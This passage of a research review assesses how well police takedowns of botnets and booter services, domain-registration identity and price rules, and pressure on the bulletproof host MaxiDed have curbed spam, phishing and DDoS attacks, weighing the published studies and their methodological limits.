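Edwards and colleagues fitted separate models to each region and country. After the Bredolab seizure, global wickedness was down 17% by the sixth week, but in the Czech Republic it had nearly doubled. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, wickedness was down significantly in South America and up in the rest of the world. After the McColo takedown, wickedness was lower in Belarus and higher in Romania, Hungary and Russia.

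The researchers suggest that botnet owners who lose machines in one country may look for vulnerable ones in others. The evidence for this displacement is only statistical. Nobody traced a botnet from one country to another, and the team found no characteristic that consistently distinguished the countries where spam rose. Twelve takedowns across dozens of countries also produce hundreds of estimates, and some of those will look significant by chance.

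### Malware delivery before and after a takedown

Ife and colleagues could see more of what the operators did, but for only three operations. They used records of 81.5 million downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. They used these to identify which servers delivered each malware family, and which programs installed it or were installed by it.

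Police and security companies acted against all three in late 2015. They sinkholed Dridex, which steals banking credentials, for 60 days, redirecting its domain names to servers the authorities controlled. Dridex's use of download servers grew throughout the sinkhole and until the end of February 2016, with servers in as many as 35 countries. Dridex also began installing other criminals' malware, including rival banking programs, which it had not been known to do before. Ife and colleagues think the operators may have been retaliating or trying to pre-empt the disruption, but they also say the sinkhole may have missed the delivery servers.

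A sinkhole and a seizure in early December targeted Dorkbot, a worm that steals data and spreads partly on USB sticks. The number of servers delivering it dropped sharply for a short time, with no visible long-term effect. The operators had already been moving from one main server to another before the takedown, through Germany, Poland, France and the Netherlands, so a further move afterwards is weak evidence that the takedown displaced them.

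The clearest change was in Upatre, a program that installs other malware. In November 2015, Russian police arrested the people behind Dyre, banking malware that Upatre often delivered. Upatre's activity fell steeply over the following weeks. It came back in April 2016, having largely replaced email services with file-sharing sites and algorithmically generated .ru domains. Nobody knows why the arrests would have reduced Upatre downloads, since Upatre delivered Dyre and not the other way round, and the Symantec data contain almost no Dyre.

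This study does not model the trend, and its data start too late to do so. The data include two weekly samples before the Dridex sinkhole, seven before the Dyre arrests and nine before the Dorkbot operation. An arrest and an earlier sinkhole had also hit Dridex before the first sample, so it has no undisturbed period to compare with. Ife and colleagues say they can only speculate about causes. The study does show that operators can change servers, countries and delivery methods within months.

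### Police action against attack-selling websites, 2016–2019

The best evidence on repeated police action concerns booters, websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it drops offline. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many buyers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

Booters often use reflection. They send small requests to badly configured servers, forging the victim's address as the sender, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge run decoy machines that pose as such servers and log the requests. Collier and colleagues used five years of these logs, and their model covers June 2016 to April 2019. They also collected the running totals of attacks that booters display on their websites. A few booters obviously inflated their totals, but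 the totals from most of the large ones varied as real data would, and attack counts in the two sources fell at the same times.

The team found five periods when there were significantly fewer attacks than the model predicted. Multiplying the average fall in each period by its length gives the number of days' worth of attacks prevented, which can be compared with the 36 to 42 days' worth of spam prevented by the McColo takedown.

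| Event | Average fall | Duration | Attacks prevented, in days of expected volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, Oct 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 27 |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, Dec 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 5 |
| Seizure of Webstresser, Apr 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 4 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, Oct 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 22 |
| FBI seizure of 15 domains, Dec 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 22 |

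The longest effect came from the closure of a forum section rather than from a seizure. HackForums was the main place where booters advertised and customers compared them, and its owner closed that section after a phone conversation with an FBI agent. Webstresser was the biggest booter of its day, yet the effect of seizing it lasted only three weeks. Collier and colleagues conclude that making booters in general hard to find works better than removing one of them, however large.

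This ranking may be unreliable because the researchers looked for drops first and then matched them to events. Their timeline has twelve police and court events in under three years, so an unrelated drop had a fair chance of falling near one. The effects of different events are also hard to separate. Police in 13 countries arrested 34 booter customers in December 2016, during the thirteen weeks credited to HackForums. The eight weeks credited to the Mirai sentencing run right up to the FBI seizure, which makes about 18 consecutive weeks below the trend. Growth may have been slowing by then, in which case the model's trend was too high.

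Differences between countries are better evidence that police action caused the falls in attacks. After Webstresser's seizure, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland but not in Russia. In the Netherlands they rose by 146%, which the team attributes to revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation. The December 2018 seizure cut attacks on American targets by 49%. It had no measurable effect in France, perhaps because France has its own French-language booters.

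*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), however, found no significant change in the traffic hitting victims or in the number of attacks after the December 2018 seizure, although traffic sent to reflecting servers fell immediately. It used traffic records from a large internet exchange and two internet providers. Collier's team suggests that these data covered too short a period, a few months around Christmas, to account for seasonal changes. The Cambridge decoys record attacks from the reflectors' side, where Kopp's team saw a fall too. Kopp's team identified attacks mainly through NTP, a protocol for setting clocks, whereas the fall in the Cambridge data was largely in attacks using LDAP, a directory protocol. The strictest definition of an attack used by Kopp's team also excluded anything under a gigabit per second, and therefore many of the small attacks that booters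 sell.

One seized booter had a spare domain ready, and within three days that domain was among the million most popular websites, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020). The market changed for longer than that. Of the three big booters that led it before the seizure, two closed and the third ended up with about 60% of the attacks that booters reported. In March 2019 a seized booter came back under a similar name, and the total reported by booters began to grow again. It kept rising while reflected attacks stayed flat. Based on separate research among booter users, Collier's team believes the booters were switching to attacks sent directly from botnets, which the decoys cannot detect. Anyone relying on the decoys alone would have overestimated the lasting benefit.

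### The waves of December 2022 and May 2023

Police tried again on a larger scale on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. American and British police arrested seven people. On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, including nine booters they had already hit in December. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied both waves using two networks of decoys, attack alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the booters' own totals.

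| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Raw fall | Modelled effect of first wave | Modelled change at Christmas 2021, without a takedown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, attacks using UDP | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

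UDP is the internet protocol that reflection attacks rely on. The percentages for the modelled effects were converted from the published coefficients. In all four sources, the modelled effect is smaller than the raw fall, partly because the raw figures compare a high point with a low point and partly because the model removes seasonal variation and the trend.

The last column weakens the evidence that the seizures worked, because two of the four sources show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. In Netscout's data, that drop was slightly bigger than the one after the seizures. The data cover only two Christmases, and the model has a separate term for each, so it provides little basis for estimating the usual holiday effect. Vu and colleagues accept that the estimate may include this effect and so be an upper bound. Still, all four sources show a drop in December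 2022, while only two show a significant one the year before, which makes it more likely that the seizures had some effect.

The drop lasted six weeks at most. This figure measures recovery time, unlike the six weeks in the spam study. At the modelled rates, the first wave prevented between 5 and 18 days' worth of attacks, less than Collier's estimate for the smaller 2018 operation. Vu and colleagues write that the 2018 effect also lasted about six weeks, but the paper they cite, by Collier's team, puts it at ten weeks or more.

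Recovery did not depend on the seized booters. Twenty-five of the 48 came back, usually under a nearly identical name and half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. New small booters filled the gap, and the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, had escaped both waves. Customers seem to have known of alternatives, since about a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites tried more than one.

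### Arrests, adverts and repeat waves

The added effect of arrests is hard to measure because police usually make them on the same day as a seizure. Court cases are easier to separate from seizures, and Collier's team found no consistent effect from them. Attacks fell after the vDOS and Mirai sentences, but not after a British court sentenced the operator of Titaniumstresser to two years in April 2017. Arrests may matter more to sellers than to buyers. Of the 23 booters that never returned after December 2022, the operators of two told their customers they were giving up, and one operator wrote that the income was too risky.

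The evidence for messages aimed at customers is stronger, mainly because one campaign had a comparison group. From late December 2017 to June 2018 the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts, shown only in Britain, that warned people searching for booters that attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues set attacks on British and American targets to 100 in June 2016 and compared their growth. During 2017 the British index rose by 3.2 points per period and the American one by 5.3. While the adverts ran, American growth increased to 6.8 points per period and British growth fell to −0.1. A sentencing in Britain just before the campaign may explain some of the difference in the first few weeks, but not a difference that lasted six months. Vu and colleagues put the campaign's cost at a few thousand pounds. They also report that the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped and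 that similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

The agency later ran fake booters, which let people register and then warned them. These sites received about 7,000 visits in the two months around the first wave, and interest in them faded after about a week. Any effect on trust is difficult to measure, but HackForums users expressed more fear of arrest after the waves than five years earlier, and fewer claimed that booters are legal.

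Repeating the seizures achieved little in the short run. None of the four sources shows a significant fall after the second wave. The AmpPot estimate was a 33% fall, but its margin of error included zero. All 11 booters returned, half of them within 42 hours. The nine that police seized twice typically had a working site one hour after registering a new domain. Traffic to the booters that had come back after the first wave fell by 70% but recovered in two weeks.

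Police have continued the takedowns regardless. They seized 27 more booters in December 2024 and identified 300 customers. In 2025 they seized nine domains and arrested four administrators, according to Ciberia's *Takedown of a DDoS-as-a-Service Operation*. In April 2026 they seized another 53 domains and emailed 75,000 people to ask them to stop, according to headlines collected by the security company Aviatrix. Vu's attack data end in June 2023, so they can't show whether waves at this pace have a cumulative effect. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), the Cambridge researchers' Light Blue Touchpaper blog post on the study, proposes a modest aim for such campaigns, a market that "never feels stable again".

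### How police choose their targets

None of these estimates come from randomly chosen targets. Edwards and colleagues included only botnets that sent large amounts of spam. For the 2022 operation, researchers working with the police ranked booters by their daily attacks and tested them, and the police targeted the largest they could reach. They left out one booter because its test attack failed, and another because its domains and hosting were all abroad. In the first wave, 88% of the domains were registered in the United States. That share fell to 69% in the second wave, so booters may be learning to register elsewhere.

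This selection can bias the results in either direction. Botnets attract attention at their peak, and many would have shrunk without any intervention, which makes takedowns look more effective than they are. Large and notorious operations may also have better backups than ordinary ones, which would make takedowns look less effective than they usually are. Ife and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to botnets that nobody has tried to take down.

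Choosing targets at random would still give a biased comparison. If police had a list of 50 booters and seized 25 at random, customers of those 25 would move to the others. The untouched group would then grow because of the seizures, and comparing the two groups would exaggerate the benefit. The comparison has to be between separate markets, as it was with the British adverts, but this is difficult because booters sell worldwide.

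## Identity and price rules for domain names

A few domain registries have tried to stop criminals from buying names, rather than relying on takedowns, by asking buyers to prove their identity or by raising prices. These rules are the closest past trial of a know-your-customer rule for an internet service. They are also easier to study than measures against booters, because each registry sets the rules for its own domain ending. When one registry tightens its rules and the others don't, researchers can see where the buyers go.

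### China's paperwork rule

For much of 2007 and 2008, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs .cn, offered names at a promotional price of one yuan ($0.10 to $0.15) and asked for very little documentation. Spammers bought .cn names in bulk as throwaway addresses, because blocking one name does not block the next. By late 2009, many networks outside China had started blocking mail that contained a .cn link, according to Spamhaus' *Congratulations to CNNIC (China)* (2009).

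CNNIC announced new rules on 11 December 2009 and began enforcing them three days later. The rules required buyers to file a paper application with supporting documents, such as a photocopy of an identity card or a company's credentials and stamped seal. CNNIC also restricted registrations by individuals and by customers of foreign registrars. The lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

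Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), followed spammers from mid-November 2009 to mid-March 2010. They collected links from three streams of spam, two sent to unused domains that accept any mail and one sent to decoy accounts. They checked their results against URIBL, a blocklist of domain names that appear in spam. To find out when spammers had bought the names, they looked up the historical registration records of 1,000 chosen at random.

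New .cn spam names almost disappeared within days. Spammers had rarely bought .ru names, but they bought a burst of them in mid-December, and from mid-January they were registering them about as fast as they had once registered .cn names. CNNIC had cleaned up .cn, but displacement was close to 100% and the total volume of spam did not change.

Spammers kept advertising .cn sites for another six weeks, then replaced them with .ru sites within a week in late January. Liu and colleagues conclude that the spammers were using up a stock of cheap .cn names. CNNIC's rule made this easy because it covered only new registrations, so existing names kept working. Stockpiling was normal practice. An earlier study of the Storm botnet, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that its spammers registered names in batches weeks before using them.

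Some spammers may also have had advance warning. Much of the fall in new .cn names came before CNNIC's announcement, and Liu and colleagues suspect inside knowledge. New .cn spam names had risen in late November, which would be consistent with spammers stocking up, although the daily counts were erratic.

The evidence covers four months and one rule change, with no model of the trend. The sample also misses names that spammers had bought but not yet advertised by mid-March, so it probably understates the later .ru registrations, and with them the displacement.

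Spamhaus had predicted that the rule would have little effect because CNNIC would check the paperwork only after the name was working, and would give a buyer with suspect papers a week to correct them. By then, blocklists have already made most spam names useless. Spamhaus wanted CNNIC to check the papers before activating the name. Its prediction was wrong for .cn, where spammers stopped buying names almost at once. They may have left over a fairly weak check because they could so easily buy names elsewhere. If so, the .cn case is poor evidence of how they would have behaved without that option.

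### Russia's rule four months on

Russia introduced its own identity rule for .ru names in April 2010. *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* (Prince, 2010) reported that in August, a third of the distinct domain names the security company M86 saw in spam ended in .ru, more than had any other ending. Nearly all of these .ru names came from two registrars. In about a month, M86 counted more than 4,000 spam names from Naunet and more than 1,800 from Reg.ru, which let customers register up to 600 names at once.

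Bradley Anstis, a vice president at M86, thought enforcement was a bigger problem than the rules themselves. When registrars apply an identity rule, it is only as strict as the laxest registrar, and spammers needed only one or two lax ones. M86 did not publish a comparable figure for the months before April, so the rule may have reduced .ru abuse somewhat, but it did not drive spammers out of .ru as CNNIC's changes drove them out of .cn.

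### Suspending names at eNom

A narrower approach is to remove particular customers without changing the rules of sale. In September 2010 eNom, a US registrar with over 8% of the world market, agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that vets online pharmacies. LegitScript would identify illegal pharmacies among eNom's customers, and eNom would suspend their domain names. A suspended name stops working, and its owner cannot move it to another registrar.

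Liu and colleagues visited sites that spam had advertised between 20 September and 31 October 2010, and used text patterns to identify the pharmacies among them. They found 14,286 pharmacy domain names ending in .com, of which eNom had registered 1,223, or 9%. They then checked what had happened to these names.

| Outcome | eNom (1,223 names) | Other registrars (13,063 names) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | 825 (67%) | Not counted separately |
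| Otherwise gone from .com before expiry | 57 (5%) | 6,111 (47%, including any suspensions) |
| Moved to another registrar | 151 (12%) | Not counted separately |
| Still active | 190 (16%) | 6,952 (53%) |

Of the 151 names that moved, 100 went to a registrar called Realtime on 27–29 October. All 100 belonged to RX-Promotion, a programme that paid spammers to bring in customers. Liu and colleagues think RX-Promotion left before eNom could suspend more names. Spammers probably transferred only names they had invested in, for example by building up a search ranking.

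The action looks less effective compared with the other registrars, where 47% of the pharmacy names also went offline early. If eNom's names would otherwise have gone offline at the same rate, the agreement removed an additional 25% or so of them. That is roughly 310 names, or about 2% of all the pharmacy names in the sample.

The suspensions also came late. Most of the 825 happened on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the team stopped collecting the spam. Storm's spam names had lasted under six days on average. Liu and colleagues count the suspensions as real losses to the spammers, but many of the names were probably no longer useful by then. They argue that a suspension has to come before a spam name would normally stop being useful, because spammers have already built that short life into their costs.

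### The end of EstDomains

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) accredits the registrars that sell generic endings such as .com, so it can put a registrar out of business by withdrawing accreditation. In October 2008 it told EstDomains, which gave an address in Delaware, that it was withdrawing the company's accreditation. Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure called EstDomains the largest registrar that online criminals used, according to iTnews' *EstDomains fighting for life*.

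ICANN moved to end its contract with EstDomains because of its president's criminal conviction, not because criminals used those names. The contract let ICANN terminate if a court convicted one of a registrar's officers of a financial crime, and an Estonian court had convicted the president, Vladimir Tsastsin, of credit card fraud, money laundering and document forgery, according to CircleID's *ICANN* (2008). EstDomains objected, and ICANN paused the process for nine days. *Notice of Termination (Termination Stay Lifted)* (Burnette, 2008) then set the termination date for 24 November.

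EstDomains' customers kept their domain names because ICANN moved about 281,000 of them to another registrar, Directi, at no cost to the owners (*281,000 Domains to be Transferred from EstDomains to Directi*, 2008). Some criminals may have lost names later if Directi was stricter, but that month's spam totals can't show whether they did, because McColo had gone offline 13 days earlier.

### Price or identity?

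CNNIC changed the price, the paperwork and the eligibility rules at nearly the same time, so we can't tell from the .cn case which change drove spammers away. Liu and colleagues emphasise price, because spammers moved to the next cheapest ending. The dates suggest that the paperwork mattered more. Spamhaus was still quoting bulk prices of 1 to 18 yuan on 17 December, and the news report that Liu and colleagues cite for the 69-yuan price is from 7 January. If the price rose between those dates, spammers had stopped buying while .cn names were still cheap. This evidence is weak, because Spamhaus may have been quoting an old price.

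Szurdi and Christin, in *Domain Registration Policy Strategies and the Fight against Online Crime* (2018), approached the question with a game-theoretic model. Registries move first, choosing a price and an identity check, and buyers respond with whatever number of names and fake identities earns them the most. A criminal who wants *n* names under *i* fake identities pays:

*C* = *i* × *a* × (*n*/*i*)^*b* + *i* × (*v* + *f*)

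Here *a* is the base price, *v* is the cost of one identity check and *f* is the black-market price of a fake identity. The exponent *b* sets how steeply the price climbs as one identity buys more names. When *b* = 1, every name costs the same. The table uses the formula to find the cheapest way to buy ten names when the base price is $10 and each check costs $4, with *b* = 2 in the cases where the price climbs.

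| Rule | Fake identities | Total for ten names |
|---|---|---|
| Flat price, no check | 1 | $100 |
| Flat price, check, fakes cost $100 | 1 | $204 |
| Climbing price, no check | 10 | $100 |
| Climbing price, check, fakes cost $10 | 10 | $240 |
| Climbing price, check, fakes cost $100 | 3 | $652 |

If sellers check identities but charge a flat price, a criminal can buy any number of names with one fake identity, which adds about ten cents per name for someone buying a thousand. If the price rises with each name a person buys but nobody checks identities, the criminal can invent a new person for every name and pay nothing extra. Identity checks and rising prices work much better together. An honest buyer of one name pays at most $14 under any of these rules.

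In the full model, when a blocklist catches one name, the criminal risks losing the others under the same identity, so better blocklists make identity rules more effective. Szurdi and Christin found that criminal registrations dropped sharply once fake identities cost about $100, roughly the price of some sets of matching personal documents on online black markets. With a steeply climbing price, typosquatters (people who register misspellings of popular names) bought 82% fewer names and botnet operators 90% fewer. But the typosquatters' profits fell by only a sixth and the botnet operators' by two-fifths, because they gave up their least valuable names first. The most successful criminals were barely affected. A registry that judged the policy only by the number of abusive names would greatly overestimate its effect.

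Criminals in the model can also go to registries that don't take part. Medium and large botnet operators gave up only when fake identities were expensive and most registries had joined. These results depend on rough guesses about what a name earns a criminal, which Szurdi and Christin varied from $1 to $3,000. They also left out investors who hold many names, whose costs would rise sharply under a climbing price.

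The price needed to deter spammers depends on what happens to the names after the sale. Szurdi and Christin cite an estimate by Neha Chachra and colleagues (2014) that names would have to cost at least $100 each to make spam unprofitable if blocklists were the only defence. If registrars shut the names down completely, less than $3 would be enough. At CNNIC's price of $10, spammers could still have made money from .cn names, but they had no reason to pay it while .ru was cheaper.

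### What phishers buy

The most detailed data on the same question come from the ICANN-funded study *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 534,000 web addresses on three phishing blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. They removed hacked websites as far as they could and kept 14,474 domain names that phishers had registered for phishing. They then collected the prices and practices of the 31 registrars that had sold those names.

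The study's first model counts phishing names for each combination of registrar and top-level domain. These counts can't show whether a rule deters phishers in particular or everybody, so a second model adds 15,400 ordinary names and estimates the odds that a given name belongs to a phisher.

| Feature of the sale | Change in number of phishing names | Change in odds that a name is a phisher's |
|---|---|---|
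| Each extra $1 of discount | +49% | +1.3% |
| Each $1 off the price itself | +7% | Not significant |
| Restrictions on who can register | −63% | −19% |
| Email or phone check before the sale | −70% | Not significant |
| Automated registration or account creation | +401% | Not significant |

The effects in the second model are much smaller. The first model does not account for the size of the registrar or the popularity of the domain ending, and size was the main explanation for phishing counts at ordinary hosting companies. Registrars with strict rules may sell fewer names to everyone, so the 19% is a better guide than the 63% to how far restrictions discourage phishers in particular.

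The 19% estimate does not isolate the effect of identity checks, because the restrictions variable combines 14 conditions, including proof of identity, a local address, age limits and membership of a profession. Registries also chose their own rules, so domain endings with strict rules may differ from the others in unmeasured ways. In the second model, price and practices together explain only about 11% of the variation, and unexplained differences between particular registrars and endings account for much more.

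Nosyk and colleagues' abstract applies the 49% figure to any cut in registration fees, and Rose and Aaron (2026) repeat it that way in *Submission of Interisle research report*. The regression supports it only for discounts, which matters a great deal for cases like .cn. At 7% per dollar, a $10 price rise would be associated with about half as many phishing names, far short of the near-total collapse in .cn spam names. But the one-yuan price was a promotion, and at 49% per dollar of discount, losing a $10 discount would be associated with a 98% fall. The study can't show how much of the .cn collapse came from the price.

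Phishers like cheap names, and nearly half of the names in the data cost $2 or less. But somebody paid $69 for usps.bar, which imitates the US Postal Service. Nosyk and colleagues suspect that cost matters less to phishers with stolen credit cards.

### Registrars and stockpiles today

Rose and Aaron, of the consultancy Interisle, found that 8.5 million (10%) of the 85 million generic domain names registered in 2025 had appeared on blocklists by May 2026. Five registrars had sold half of the blocklisted names. Another registrar, NICENIC, sold far fewer names than any of those five, but 88% of its names appeared on blocklists.

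Other registrars and registries sell many names with little abuse. The .xyz ending nearly doubled in size during 2025, and only 3.8% of its new names reached a blocklist, compared with 34.6% for .top. Rose and Aaron could not say how .xyz grew with so little abuse. They put the figure for registrars owned by Tucows, eNom's parent company, at 3.0%. eNom has improved a lot since critics ranked it among the worst registrars for fake pharmacies, but criminals have found many other sellers.

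Spammers can also change registrars quickly. Between the winter of 2025–26 and the following spring, spam names at the registrar Gname fell by 313,000, or 62%, while those at Spaceship rose by 325,000, to five times their earlier number (Cybercrime Information Center, *Spam Activity*, 2026). Spam names also rose steeply at several other registrars, so this was not just a shift from Gname to Spaceship. The data do not include a reason for Gname's fall.

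Some criminals now routinely buy domain names and leave them unused for months, because blocklists score new names as less trustworthy. Rose and Aaron found that 2.3 million names bought in 2024 first appeared on a blocklist between June and December 2025, at least five months after purchase. If a registry introduced an identity rule for new names today, some criminals would already have far more than six weeks' supply.

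Failures to identify customers also affect existing rules, such as sanctions. In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned FUNNULL, a company that provides websites for investment scams, which barred American companies from dealing with it. The FBI also published more than 332,000 domain names linked to FUNNULL. Rose and Aaron attribute thousands of later .loan registrations to the company, including large sets at US registrars. Many of the names were sequential five-digit numbers, such as 12529.loan, so the registrars could have recognised the pattern even without knowing the customer's name.

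### Registrant checks under NIS2

Article 28 of NIS2, the European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires domain name registries and registrars across all member states to collect accurate data on registrants and verify it. The article does not specify who must verify the data, what they must check or how, as noted in *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off* by SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain.

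An EU working group has recommended confirming that the registrant's email address and phone number work. This advice is not binding, according to the DNS Research Federation's *NIS2 Cooperation Group guidance*, and countries have adopted different rules. The Danish registry Punktum dk told its customers that Denmark's order, which took effect in January 2026, requires checking either the email address or the phone number, and only at registration. Germany's law took effect in December 2025, and its registry now runs an automated risk assessment on every new .de name and change of owner, according to IP Twins' *NIS2 for Domain Name Managers* (2026). Austria passed its law in December 2025, to take effect on 1 October 2026, according to nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026*. The DNS Research Federation warns that these differences may lead registrants to forum shop, as spammers did between .cn and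 .ru.

Some companies now check more than contact details. The German hosting company Hetzner has hired iDenfy, an identity verification firm, to check new customers, according to Webhosting.today's *NIS2 Is Reshaping Hosting Whether You Are Ready or Not* (2026).

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of abuse before and after any of these rules took effect. The lighter versions probably won't change much. Of the 31 registrars that sold the phishing names in the INFERMAL study, 26 already sent a confirmation email when a customer opened an account, a check that a criminal can pass with a disposable address. Passing a phone check costs a little more, and passing a document check costs more still. Szurdi and Christin's model predicts a large drop in registrations with document checks.

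*NIS2 and domain names*, published by the registry SIDN, suggests starting with email checks and adding electronic identity cards if abuse data show that email is not enough. Those data will be hard to get. ICANN requires registrars and registries to publish registration data for generic endings, but the equivalent data are patchy or missing for national endings such as .de and .dk, over which European registries have the most control.

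## What seized records show about the hosting business

Spamtraps, decoy machines and registration data measure hosting from the outside. The best inside view comes from MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. The police seized its servers and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. Dutch investigators restored the company's customer and sales database and gave researchers access to it. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses the database to reconstruct the business from January 2011 until the shutdown.

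MaxiDed's staff could have falsified their own records, so researchers compared them with other sources. Police had wiretapped the database server for more than two years before the raid, and the intercepted data matched the seized data. For a sample of over 50 servers, the supplier prices in the database also matched those on two hosting companies' websites. MaxiDed logged 31 payments through the online service WebMoney in one ten-day period, but the researchers could match only 17 of them with WebMoney's own records. Police had obtained those records for only one account, so the other 14 payments may have gone through other accounts.

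### A shop for other companies' servers

MaxiDed was a web shop, legally a company in Dominica, where 14 outside merchants sold servers that belonged to ordinary hosting companies. It had no network or IP addresses of its own. A merchant typically copied offers from a hosting company's website or auction page, raised the price, and selected which of twelve kinds of abuse to allow. The customer paid MaxiDed in advance, and MaxiDed kept 20% and passed the rest to the merchant, who then rented the server. Customers saw only the MaxiDed name and did not know the merchants existed.

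The public list of permitted abuse ranged from file sharing to "spoofing" (sending traffic under a forged address, as reflection attacks require). Botnet control servers were not on the list, but when one of the researchers asked for one over live chat before the raid, the operator offered several and said the company did not advertise them.

Supply far exceeded demand at MaxiDed. Over seven years it listed 56,113 server packages, of which 14,931 openly allowed abuse. Customers bought only about a fifth of the packages that allowed abuse. MaxiDed had 308,396 registered accounts, but most appeared in three bursts and were probably fake. Only 6,782 customers ever bought a server, and two-thirds of them bought at least one that allowed abuse.

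MaxiDed's customers carried most of the risk of a takedown, because they lost their prepaid rent if the hosting company shut a machine down. Customers who planned riskier activities rented for shorter periods. Noroozian and colleagues think "bulletproof" is the wrong word for such a business and suggest "agile abuse enabler".

| Riskiest activity the package allowed | Median monthly price of listed packages | Median rental period | Servers shut down early over complaints |
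|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse allowed | $50 | 91 days | 16% |
| File sharing, pirated or adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% |
| Chained VPNs, servers for torrents | $55 | 90 days | 23% |
| Link spam, gambling, fake pharmacies | $108 | 61 days | 20% |
| Scanning the internet for weak machines | $164 | 46 days | 15% |
| Forged addresses | $174 | 31 days | 19% |

Hosting companies shut down 2,656 of the 14,256 servers early (19%). The rate was 20% for servers where abuse was allowed and 16% for the rest, a surprisingly small gap. Some customers evidently bought the cheaper servers and abused them anyway, which annoyed MaxiDed's staff because those customers should have paid for the more expensive servers that permitted it. The riskiest servers were probably more likely to be shut down on any given day, since a 31-day rental leaves less time for complaints to take effect.

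The 19% understates how many servers drew complaints, because a complaint did not always end the rental. In one case, MaxiDed gave the customer a new address and reinstalled the server. In another, it asked for a $300 "abuse fee" to switch a suspended server back on. Blocklists missed most of the customers. In 2017, Spamhaus's domain blocklist, which caught more than any other list the team checked that year, flagged 696 of the 3,573 domains on MaxiDed's servers and 40 of the 906 IP addresses.

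### A thin profit

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million in seven years. Customers paid $1.49 million of this through WebMoney, $1.32 million in bitcoin and $0.58 million by other methods. Over the years MaxiDed accepted 23 payment methods, and customers used 20 of them. PayPal became hard to use during 2015, and around the end of 2017 MaxiDed added eight cryptocurrencies, apparently in case payment companies cut it off.

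MaxiDed paid $1.59 million to merchants and $1.53 million to hosting companies for servers that it resold directly. That left $280,618, from which the owners had to pay for staff, offices and equipment. Annual profit peaked at $278,266 in 2013 and fell to $7,111 in 2016, and the company lost $306,048 in 2017.

One reason for the poor result is that MaxiDed's operators never paid for the servers they rented through it to run DepFile, a file-sharing service and major hub for child sexual abuse material. By the end DepFile owed $399,123, about as much as MaxiDed's 20% commission on the merchants' sales. If DepFile had paid, MaxiDed's profit would have been about $680,000. Even if the whole debt dated from 2017 and 2018, paying it would still have left MaxiDed with a loss of about $92,000 over its last 17 months. DepFile made $4.4 million between 2013 and 2018. Noroozian and colleagues speculate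 that MaxiDed was worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers than as a business.

Permission to abuse a server cost less than most people in the field had assumed. The median list price of a virtual server was $25 a month without permission and $35 with it, a 40% markup. For a physical server, it was $95 without and $146 with, a 54% markup. Noroozian and colleagues describe this as a markup over technically similar servers, but they only separate virtual servers from physical ones, so some of the difference may come from better hardware. Most of the listed packages also never sold.

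MaxiDed's margin was so low that a 9% rise in what it paid its suppliers would have wiped out its recorded profit. The researchers conclude that raising costs may be one of the few workable ways to put pressure on such a host.

The same low margin also makes the pressure easier to escape. A host can pass cost increases on to its customers, and MaxiDed's customers had spent only about $500 each on average. Recovering the whole $280,618 from them would have added about $41 per customer over seven years, which is little for someone earning money from fraud. Owners with a second business like DepFile can also run the host at a loss.

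Legitimate hosting companies also have low margins, and they would have to do the customer checks that raise a bulletproof host's costs. Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers*, reason that firms selling cheap shared hosting are unlikely to prioritize security because competition leaves them little to spend on it.

### Chokepoints that turned out not to be

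The researchers looked for a chokepoint in MaxiDed's supply chain. The merchants were a possible one, because two of the 14 offered 89% of the packages that allowed abuse and made 70% of the sales. (The paper's discussion puts their share of sales at 94%, but elsewhere the paper gives that figure for five merchants.) But the merchants' identities were visible only in MaxiDed's database. Closing MaxiDed probably cost them no more than some unpaid invoices, and they could take their offers to another marketplace.

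MaxiDed's servers came from 394 hosting companies, but 15 of them hosted half of the servers that allowed abuse, and 57 hosted 80%. Pressure on the top 15 might have helped for a while. However, the two main merchants had only five of those 15 in common, so none of the companies seems to have offered anything the merchants could not find elsewhere. The larger merchant of risky servers rotated among suppliers and always had machines for scanning or forged traffic.

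WebMoney would have been a chokepoint in the early years, before customers began paying in bitcoin. By 2018 the researchers saw only two options left: raising the host's costs and closing the marketplace. Closures are rare and hard to repeat, but MaxiDed advertised openly on the ordinary web. A credible threat of prosecution could force such firms to hide, which is expensive and makes them harder for customers to find.

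### Finding resold networks in address records

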